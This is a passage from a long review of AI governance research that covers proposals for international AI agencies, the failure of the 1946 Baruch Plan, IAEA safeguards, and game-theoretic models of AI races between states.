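| A party risks little if the other side cheats | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| Neither side has much other incentive to cheat | Unfavourable |

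The risk from cheating depends partly on "breakout time", the time a cheater needs to gain a dangerous advantage. If this takes years, the other side can respond. The risk also depends on whether the technology favours defence, and on whether anyone expects the next generation of AI to transform the balance of power.

Dafoe did not test these conjectures or say how much each one matters, so readers cannot combine the table's entries into a probability. The conditions can also substitute for one another; for example, full verification would leave two states with little need for trust, and vice versa.

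Only the judgement about trust depended directly on relations between China and the West. Those relations have since worsened, but the judgement was already open to doubt in 2018. In the same agenda, Dafoe reported complaints that China was using its market power to extract technical knowledge from Western firms, and he thought this was arguably the motive for the Trump administration's trade war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda meant partly for American national security officials, described four possible futures. In one, a US national project leads to American dominance of the world. In another, countries keep AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. The remaining two are a coordinated global halt and continued private development with little government involvement.

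If a lack of trust now makes an agreement less likely, states would need a stronger belief in shared danger, better verification, or longer warning of a breach to compensate. Distrust may also make it harder for states to believe that the danger is shared, since a government can dismiss a rival's warnings about AI as an attempt to slow it down.

### Four agencies facing the same breach

Dafoe's four models for an international agency show how much autonomy states would give up for each increase in security. Suppose a national laboratory trains a powerful system without running a safety test the agency's rules require.

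If the agency only writes standards, other states would have to discover the breach and decide on a response themselves.

An agency modelled on the IAEA or the World Trade Organization would look for breaches and could authorise sanctions, but a powerful country might accept them if it expected a large enough advantage from its AI system.

An enforcement agency could stop the laboratory itself, but it would need some means of coercion that even a great power could not resist, and Dafoe did not say what that might be.

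Under the strongest model, the Atomic Development Authority, the agency would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, so no national laboratory would have it. Dafoe noted that such an agency would have to be sufficiently outside the control of the great powers, which would mean that they had to give up a technology of great military value. A secret project would still be possible, but it would have to start without the agency's technology.

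An institution becomes harder to design as it gains power. An agency that only writes standards needs a fair way to choose its experts and adopt their advice. Once it can accuse a country of a breach, it also needs rights of access, an appeals procedure and protection from pressure by its largest members. An enforcement agency needs a rule about who can order it to act against a state. If the agency builds advanced AI itself, someone also has to decide what the AI is for and who benefits from it. Dafoe wrote that even the weaker institutions would need careful design to reassure powerful countries and ensure competent, well-motivated staff, and that the strongest would need it most.

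Proposals at both ends of this range reappeared in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* included a proposal for an organisation that would set norms and standards and help countries apply them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposed a single facility for developing advanced AI, with a ban on such development everywhere else.

### The danger of concentrated power

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the existential-risk institutes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach". Its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that humanity therefore has an overwhelming duty to get there. Cremer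 and Kemp thought very few people hold this combination of views.

They were criticising the study of existential risk, particularly Bostrom's work, and did not single out Dafoe's agenda. But their objection also applies to the desideratum of rapid progress towards superintelligence, which Bostrom and colleagues justified partly by the prospect of settling space. People who would be content with a safe and fair world at today's level of technology have no obvious reason to want such progress. The other arguments for it are based on more widely shared wishes, such as better health and longer lives.

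Cremer and Kemp were more worried about what governments might do with such ideas. The larger a threat seems, the easier it is to justify emergency powers, and governments often keep those powers after the emergency. They noted that the danger of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. They also cited a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. Bostrom had described a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anyone who is about to use a devastating technology. Cremer and Kemp argued that an aspiring autocrat could easily use such proposals.

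This evidence comes from national governments, and an agency that answers to many states might behave differently. However, Dafoe had drawn a similar lesson from the history of atomic control, which he studied with Waqar Zaidi. In his 2019 slides, he concluded that secrecy and fear bring power at home.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider any policy for reducing these risks before governments adopted it. They also thought the field had dismissed bans too quickly, and cited the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. Their democratic checks would be hard to combine with the wish for global decisions that take less time than a treaty, but fit better with slowing AI development, the alternative that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn allowed.

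The worry persisted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which warns that centralising AI in one organisation could help an oppressive government monopolise it, and finds no widespread agreement on how to govern such an organisation. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considered a superintelligent AI that holds limited authority over people. Courts and legislatures can supervise a central bank because they can understand what it does. Every check on a superintelligence would depend on people being able to follow its reasoning, so if they could not, the checks would tend to fail together. Rost thought better design could limit the AI's mandate and make the arrangement more resilient, but could not by itself give citizens reasons they understand or free them from permanent dependence on a much more capable ruler. A human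 agency that governs AI would avoid these problems only as long as it did not leave its decisions to its own superintelligence.

### The replies of 2022

Critics of ideal governance could draw on Karl Popper and other liberal thinkers of the Cold War, who had argued that utopian politics leads to violence because people who are sure of their goal will sacrifice almost anything to reach it. In 2022, defenders of ideal governance replied that a plan for institutions need not tell people how to live, and that its designers can revise it as they learn more. This is a good answer for a standards agency, whose rules states can rewrite or ignore, but it is less reassuring for an agency with a monopoly on advanced AI, which might refuse to give up its power even if its designers had meant the monopoly to be temporary.

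Other sceptics doubted that blueprints were useful when nobody could predict how AI would develop. The defenders answered that goals can guide policy without a detailed forecast. For example, they argued that governments should support AI that works alongside human workers if people want machines to do only the tedious jobs, but that a basic income is more important if people would rather not have to work. The defenders had more trouble with the complaint that talk of digital citizens and space settlement sounds strange enough to discredit the field, and one of them admitted that they had underrated this objection.

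That April, Holden Karnofsky offered a more practical defence in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, which by Cremer and Kemp's count had given the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million. Karnofsky reported that he had spoken with the heads of several organisations that were dissatisfied with every standard structure. An AI company whose product might change the world has good reason not to leave its decisions to shareholders. A nonprofit may struggle to raise money, and its board may answer to no one. Founders who keep a majority of the votes are close to being dictators. A small, little-known company cannot realistically hold a worldwide election. Karnofsky wished he could send these organisations to an expert on the alternatives, but he knew of little research beyond voting theory. He feared that a company's structure would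 become harder to change as more people acquired a stake in it.

Some of Karnofsky's suggestions were close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for. One was sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lot. In his example, 1,000 randomly selected Americans would spend several months studying the presidential candidates, perhaps with pay, and then vote on behalf of everyone else. He also wanted researchers to collect reports from companies, co-operatives and shared houses that had tried unusual structures, so that new organisations could learn which problems to expect.

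## The Baruch Plan as a test of international control

The main attempt to create an international owner for a dangerous technology concerned atomic energy. Between 1944 and 1946, scientists and officials drew up plans for its "international control", by which they meant binding multilateral rules or an international owner. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under one of these plans, the Baruch Plan, but the talks had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

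### From Bohr's appeals to the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned of an arms race before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. He wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. Roosevelt mainly came away from their meeting thinking that Bohr might be a security risk, though Bohr believed he had made an impression. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a serious crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

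In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, proposed that countries first share basic science through a UN agency, then gradually accept inspections and exchange information about their raw materials and facilities. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a modified version of this plan after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. At a conference in Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to the creation of a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study international control.

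Byrnes then set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and under David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of its report, which the committee finished in March 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspecting national facilities would not be enough, and proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own and operate all mining, refining and production of the raw materials for bombs. The authority would also have a monopoly on every activity with a military use, including weapons research. Countries could keep their own power stations and peaceful laboratories, which the authority would license and inspect.

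The authority would spread its plants across many countries. If it collapsed, no country would have most of the world's atomic facilities on its soil, so joining would be less risky.

The plan also relied on the authority supplying power stations with "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. This would have let the authority clearly separate civilian from military uses. The report acknowledged that the protection was not foolproof, and other scientists correctly criticised the idea as impractical soon after the plan became public. The report also left open whether the authority would destroy America's existing bombs or keep them to police the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because supporters of international control disagreed about it.

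### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority but gave it a smaller role, leaving mining and refining to private companies. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council member able to veto it. He also insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources. These changes made the plan safer for the United States and better for business. They also made it recognisably his own, which mattered to him, as he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report.

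Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, counter-proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would oversee compliance, both under a Security Council whose permanent members kept their vetoes. Historians believe the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

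By mid-1946, the American government had also given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Nine lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study nuclear technology rather than aviation, chemical weapons or the internet. They chose it because governments recognised its power as soon as it appeared, and its effects were uncertain enough to provoke a wide debate. Many influential people thought it threatened human survival. The science was complex and moving fast, and rival states were already competing. It was also a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

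| Lesson | An example from the period |
|---|---|
| Radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances | Truman's government proposed an international authority with more intrusive powers than anything in the UN Charter |
| Supporters have different motives and change their minds | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to make the Soviet Union liberalise first in July 1945, and had dropped the demand by September |
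| Support from realists, who think first of national power, may be crucial | Baruch supported international control weakly and abandoned it when talks stalled |
| Secrecy and security will play a central role | News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 sharply reduced support for international control |
| The public will have a powerful influence | Domestic pressure made Truman commit to the principle before Byrnes had sought anything from Moscow in return |
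| Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them naive | Oppenheimer taught the rest of his committee how atomic energy worked, then led the drafting |
| Governments muddle through instead of following a grand strategy | Baruch appointed friends with little knowledge of atomic matters as his advisers |
| A workable scheme is hard to agree on | Each side proposed an order of steps that exposed the other |
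| Trying to cooperate carries risks of its own | Talks could reveal secrets, offend allies and slow a country's own programme |

Several American generals wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, called for the United States to threaten war.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. Groves was confident partly because he was buying up the world's uranium, and few people could challenge his reasoning because the effort was a state secret. Others assumed that the Soviet economy was too damaged to pay for a bomb, but Carl Shulman pointed out to Zaidi and Dafoe that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times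 the cost of the Manhattan Project.

Secrecy also misled the American military. In January 1946, planners wrote a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

Public opinion was influential but did not clearly favor any one policy. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. A month later, only 17% supported control through the Security Council, while 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

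### Who would go first

International control could not begin all at once, so any agreement had to set an order of steps. This created a staging problem, because the side that made the first major concession would be vulnerable if the other side then withdrew.

If the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan and the process had broken down after the survey, the United States would have learned where Soviet uranium was and how far Soviet research had progressed. It would also have kept its bombs and the factories that made them. The Soviet Union would have gained almost nothing in return. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave early and lose little.

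Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected to the plan on these grounds in 1946. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. In Wallace's view, Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards, after which the Americans would "decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

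The survey could also have put the Soviet Union in physical danger. In the late 1940s, American planners had great difficulty choosing targets there because they knew so little about its facilities. The survey would have given them some of the missing information while prominent Americans were calling for a preventive attack.

Gromyko's sequence put the United States at risk instead. If the agreement had collapsed after the United States destroyed its bombs within three months, the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union could have continued its own bomb programme in the meantime.

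Smaller, alternating steps would have reduced these risks, but some steps are hard to divide or reverse. Revealing the location of a mine, unlike dismantling a bomb, cannot be undone. The two sides also have to agree on how much each step is worth. An American who believed Groves would have wanted far more in exchange for giving up the monopoly than one who believed Bush.

Better sequencing would also not have settled how much inspectors could see. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory of the transparency-security trade-off explains why inspections that reassure one side can endanger the other. Drawing on this theory, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

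### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch and his team concentrated instead on the Security Council veto. He argued that a country that violated the treaty should not be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the issue hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could respond as they saw fit, including by declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Abolishing the veto would not make such a war any easier to fight. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

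These critics were right about a country that deliberately raced to build a bomb. Their argument was weaker for smaller disputes, such as a country turning an inspector away from a mine, where the others would want a ruling and would be unlikely to go to war. The Soviets also had a reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN, and one of Gromyko's scientific advisers expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. Even so, a compromise on the veto would not have changed the order in which the two countries made concessions.

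### Why Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American leaders wanted to keep theirs as a defence against the Soviet army and a source of diplomatic power. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

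Clearer American policymaking would therefore probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who feared an arms race far more. They are less sure of the Soviet side of this account because historians have had less material on it.

If the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, it is harder to learn from. All the obstacles were present at once, so the episode cannot show which ones would have been enough to defeat the plan on their own. The staging problem, for example, might be manageable between countries with fewer other disputes.

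### Which lessons carry over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear work. AI research is more public and international, and the field is cheaper to enter. AI is also already in use across the economy, so restricting it would cost more. Its accident risks are harder to explain and probably harder to manage, and compliance with an agreement would be harder to verify. Additional nuclear weapons add less to a state's security once it has enough to retaliate after an attack, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI.

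The circumstances also differed. In 1946 the world had just been through a catastrophic war and had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. A dangerous AI system might not cause a visible disaster before governments have to decide how to control it. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and that the powers knew more about each other. Like Dafoe's 2018 judgement about trust, this comparison looks less favourable today.

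Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a sample of one. A single large shock could have changed the result, so they advise readers to give more weight to how people formed beliefs and made decisions than to the outcome.

The staging problem holds up best under both cautions because it follows from the structure of the exchange, so one clear example is enough to show how it works. It might be milder for AI if both sides already had similar systems, since neither would be giving up a monopoly. But inspectors in an AI laboratory might see research methods or gain access to model files, which their own country could copy, whereas a survey of Soviet uranium would have revealed where it was without transferring any of it.

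The lesson about radical proposals also holds, but it shows only that a government might offer to give up a powerful technology. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and the war and Hiroshima were among the main reasons it happened in 1946.

The Baruch Plan's reliance on denatured fuel is a warning for AI even if the two technologies have little in common. An AI treaty that depended on an unproven way to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones would be just as fragile. The lesson on secrecy needs some adjustment, because companies now hold much of the kind of information that Groves controlled. AI research is also more open, so outsiders have a better chance of checking insiders' claims.

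I would put less weight on what the episode suggests about scientists, realists and the public. 

The lessons of the Baruch Plan depend heavily on American politics in 1946. Most atomic scientists then backed the Acheson-Lilienthal report and had no commercial stake in a rival plan, whereas many leading AI researchers work for competing companies.

### Grace and Ord on the years before Hiroshima

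*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Two of them study the years before the bomb existed, when its danger was still theoretical. In that respect, those years are more like the present situation with advanced AI than 1946 is.

Katja Grace's 2015 study follows the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the danger early. He tried to persuade other physicists to keep research on nuclear fission secret, and he alerted policymakers. According to Hatz, Grace found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. His campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Grace's study adds a case of someone acting before any disaster had happened. The case is also uncomfortable because Szilard lobbied the American government in 1939 to start a bomb programme.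 Tomasik's friend similarly feared that warning governments about an AI race might encourage them to join it.

Toby Ord's 2022 report on the atomic bomb's development describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Ord argued that even if AI developers had security as tight as at Los Alamos, important ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He concluded that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because they would have little time for it then.

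If Ord is right about leaks, an American lead in AI could be much shorter than the United States expects. That would weaken a popular argument for racing. In a 2024 essay discussed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe.

Grace's and Ord's studies do not add new historical cases, because all three studies concern the atomic bomb. Ord noted that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise.

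### Calls for a Baruch Plan for AI

People drew lessons from the Baruch Plan long before they worried about AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study of why the plan failed, *The Baruch Plan*, came out as American negotiators prepared for the second round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. Writers in recent AI debates have used the plan both as a warning and as a model.

In a 2025 RAND report, which Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The warning fits the staging problem well, but it does not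 fully explain what happened in 1946, because Stalin would probably have rejected a fairer offer too.

The most literal revival of the Baruch Plan is a campaign group, which Guerreschi (2025) describes in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*. The coalition is lobbying about a dozen people who could influence President Trump to lead a treaty with China. Guerreschi attributes the original plan's failure to the need for agreement among the five countries with vetoes. To avoid that problem, Guerreschi calls for a radical new process in which states would draft a global AI treaty together in an open constituent assembly.

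This repeats Baruch's focus on the veto. An assembly could change who votes on a treaty, but the leading AI powers would still have to decide who reveals or gives up what first. Guerreschi is also encouraged by how much became politically possible in the dire circumstances of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe support that point, but their caveat about Hiroshima fully applies to it.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) is more tentative. Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most, but suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly. A version on LessWrong, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, captures the staging problem by calling America's promise to disarm later a "pinky promise". The essay's example of a partial measure is the IAEA, founded in 1957. Both superpowers had large arsenals by then, so the comparison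 does not show that a weaker agency would have succeeded in 1946. The essay also stresses how hard it is to reach agreements with dictatorships, although many American leaders were only weakly committed to the Baruch Plan.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, presents the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty. That reluctance helps explain Stalin's opposition to inspectors, but it explains less about the American wish to keep the bomb as a defence against the Soviet army.

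*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, cautions that a precedent shows a measure is feasible but does not guarantee that it will work for AI. No country ever put the Baruch Plan into practice, so it does not show even that international control is feasible.

Rendall and colleagues note that many current ideas for preventing an AI race have precedents in proposals to control nuclear weapons. They ask whether states would accept the monitoring that a limit on AI development would require. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The Atomic Development Authority was supposed to control the bomb by owning the uranium, but an authority that owned the most advanced AI chips would lose control as developers learned to do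 without them.

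## A safeguards agency on the model of the IAEA

The Baruch Plan would have given an Atomic Development Authority ownership of the raw materials for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened eleven years after the plan failed, leaves those materials with states and checks what they do with them. It calls these checks safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, keeps accounts of what enters and leaves them, and admits inspectors. The inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, because missing material may mean the state is making a weapon.

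### How the agency's powers grew

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it had a mandate to inspect but no general rules for doing so. Its first safeguards document, from 1961, covered only small reactors, and inspectors could go only where a state had agreed to let them, often as a condition of receiving foreign equipment or fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went much further, obliging every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

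IAEA inspectors used to check mostly what a state had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the programme was discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Each state decides whether to accept it.

The IAEA is small for its task. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, put its budget at $700 million and its staff at about 2,500, less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department. A board of governors from some member states meets five times a year to oversee the agency's work and judge whether states have complied. The agency has no enforcement powers of its own, so in the hardest cases it has relied on the UN Security Council.

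### What states received for giving up the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally much more one-sided. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) recount that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade.

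The superpowers revised the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, all members promise to help each other with peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

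The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a trade. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer was still essential to winning over the states that would have to give something up. Swango himself records that non-aligned countries and the superpowers' own allies demanded something in exchange.

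About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, although many of the other countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. Chesterman notes that even the IAEA's own history calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race.

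### Two legal designs for AI

In 2019 Reinmar Nindler proposed an International Enforcement Agency to carry out a treaty on safe AI research and development. According to *International AI Institutions*, it would draft safety protocols, and in extreme cases the Security Council could back it with force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Nindler took the agency's mission almost word for word from the IAEA's statute, replacing "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence".

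The wording borrowed from the IAEA requires the agency to ensure that its own assistance does not serve a military purpose. This duty would not cover a military project that never asked for assistance, so the treaty on safe research would have to cover such projects separately. The agency could threaten force against a small state that ran a dangerous laboratory, but not against the states most likely to build advanced AI, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action by the Security Council.

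Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would have a narrower mandate. States and industry standards would handle most risks, and the agency would focus on a few red lines. The main one would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. Another would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman compared this to the transponders that identify aircraft. He thought a public register would be unworkable, since it might have to include every computer program, but he thought systems could carry a digital signature in their code.

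Enforcement would be gradual. The agency would set safety standards and share information about rogue systems. It would also help identify who was responsible for them, though Chesterman admitted this might be impossible. States would report emergencies that threatened their neighbours, and the agency would coordinate the response. The Security Council might step in if an emergency threatened international peace.

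Chesterman thought that stricter laws would attract fewer states, which is a good reason for a narrow mandate. However, his design postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to limit research on superintelligence. He expected states to agree at first only on the principle of human control, then to review progress periodically and reconsider limits. Until they agreed to limits, the agency would have little power over a company training a more capable system that nobody had yet shown to be uncontrollable.

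He also wanted a bargain between the most advanced states and the rest, but did not determine when a leading state would gain from one.

### When a leader gains by sharing

Stafford and Trager studied this problem with a mathematical model of two states competing in AI research. Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, measured in whole units, and one state starts ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Doing research lowers its payoff by 1, yields a new unit of knowledge with probability *ν*, and causes an accident with probability *φ*. An accident lowers both states' payoffs by *λ*, whichever state caused it.

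Each discovery that is new to both states has a probability *θ* of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. At the end of each period, the leading state can share some of its knowledge with the other.

A unit of knowledge that both states have gives each of them *α*/2 in every later period. If only the leader has it, the leader gets the full *α*. After the breakthrough, the winner also gains *τ* per period and the loser loses *κ*. Both states discount the future, so a payoff one period away is worth *δ* times as much as the same payoff today.

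Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader does not have to share anything after the final breakthrough. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. No court or agency enforces the terms, so the deal holds only if each state prefers it to a race.

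Both states can benefit. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

Intuitively, a race should be easier to avoid when the laggard has little hope of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect", and it holds when basic advances are not too valuable. If these advances are worth very little, a distant laggard drops out without a deal. If they are worth somewhat more, the laggard would keep researching, but the leader may share technology with it to avoid the accidents that research would cause. The laggard accepts because it values free technology more than a slim chance of victory.

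When basic advances are even more valuable, a large gap between the leader and the laggard can make a deal impossible, because the leader shares only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. The laggard, however, cooperates only if it is not too close. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

### A numerical example

Suppose research succeeds 40% of the time (*ν* = 0.4) and one frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough (*θ* = 0.1). Let *α* = 0.9, *δ* = 0.95, *τ* = 1 and *κ* = 4, and suppose accidents from each state's research cause both states an average loss of 0.25 per period.

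Even a laggard that is far behind has a 40% chance, in each period of research, of a discovery that would bring it a gain of 0.45 in every later period. Those gains are worth 8.55 today, so a period of research brings the laggard an average gain of 3.42, against a loss of 1.25, including accidents. It will therefore keep researching however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it something better.

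The model's rules give the following values for each state's future gains and losses, excluding income from knowledge it already has. The laggard decides at the start of a period, and the leader decides just after making a discovery, when it is due to hand over a unit.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | The laggard breaks the deal |
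| 2 units | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 units | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | The leader breaks the deal |

Both states keep the deal only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard prefers to race because a single discovery could bring it level. At a gap of 3, withholding a unit is worth 8.55 to the leader, which can do so more safely because the laggard is much less likely to catch up.

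Now suppose the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4. However large or small the gap, the laggard would accept the deal, because it can tolerate losing, but the leader would refuse to share, because it has less to fear from a race. In this model, higher stakes can make cooperation possible by making the leader more afraid of being overtaken.

### Cheating and cash payments

In the basic model, each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also considered a laggard that can research in secret while it continues to receive technology. Secret research sometimes makes the deal fail, but the deal can still hold if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or if accidents are very likely or very damaging, because secret research is then not worth the expense and the risk.

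In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but bad luck may end it. A leader that makes no discoveries for long enough will have nothing new to give, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because the gap widens with each discovery. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing earlier, the leader would expect it to, and neither would agree to the deal in the first place. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Cash still works in some cases, including some in which technology sharing does not.

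The bargain has a serious limitation for anyone worried about superintelligence, because the leader still builds transformative AI. The deal reduces accidents along the way but does nothing to make building it safe. Stafford and Trager considered only the two competitors' interests, and accepted that a complete ban on the most dangerous technologies might be better for humanity.

### When help makes a race more dangerous

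The model also assumes that technology is safe for the laggard to use once the leader has tested it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) looked more closely at the decision to use a risky technology, modelling two rivals with no agreement between them. Each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state gets 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

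Improving safety can backfire in this model. In one example with *e* = 0.3, one state is ahead of the other. Both states hold off on deploying their most powerful versions if doing so would give each more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and both deploy them if the chance is below about 17%. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the risk again, since both states would already be deploying those versions.

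Narrowing the gap can make the race safer or more dangerous. A laggard is most dangerous when it badly wants to win and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of working. It may gamble on that technology, but if it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is much weaker, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

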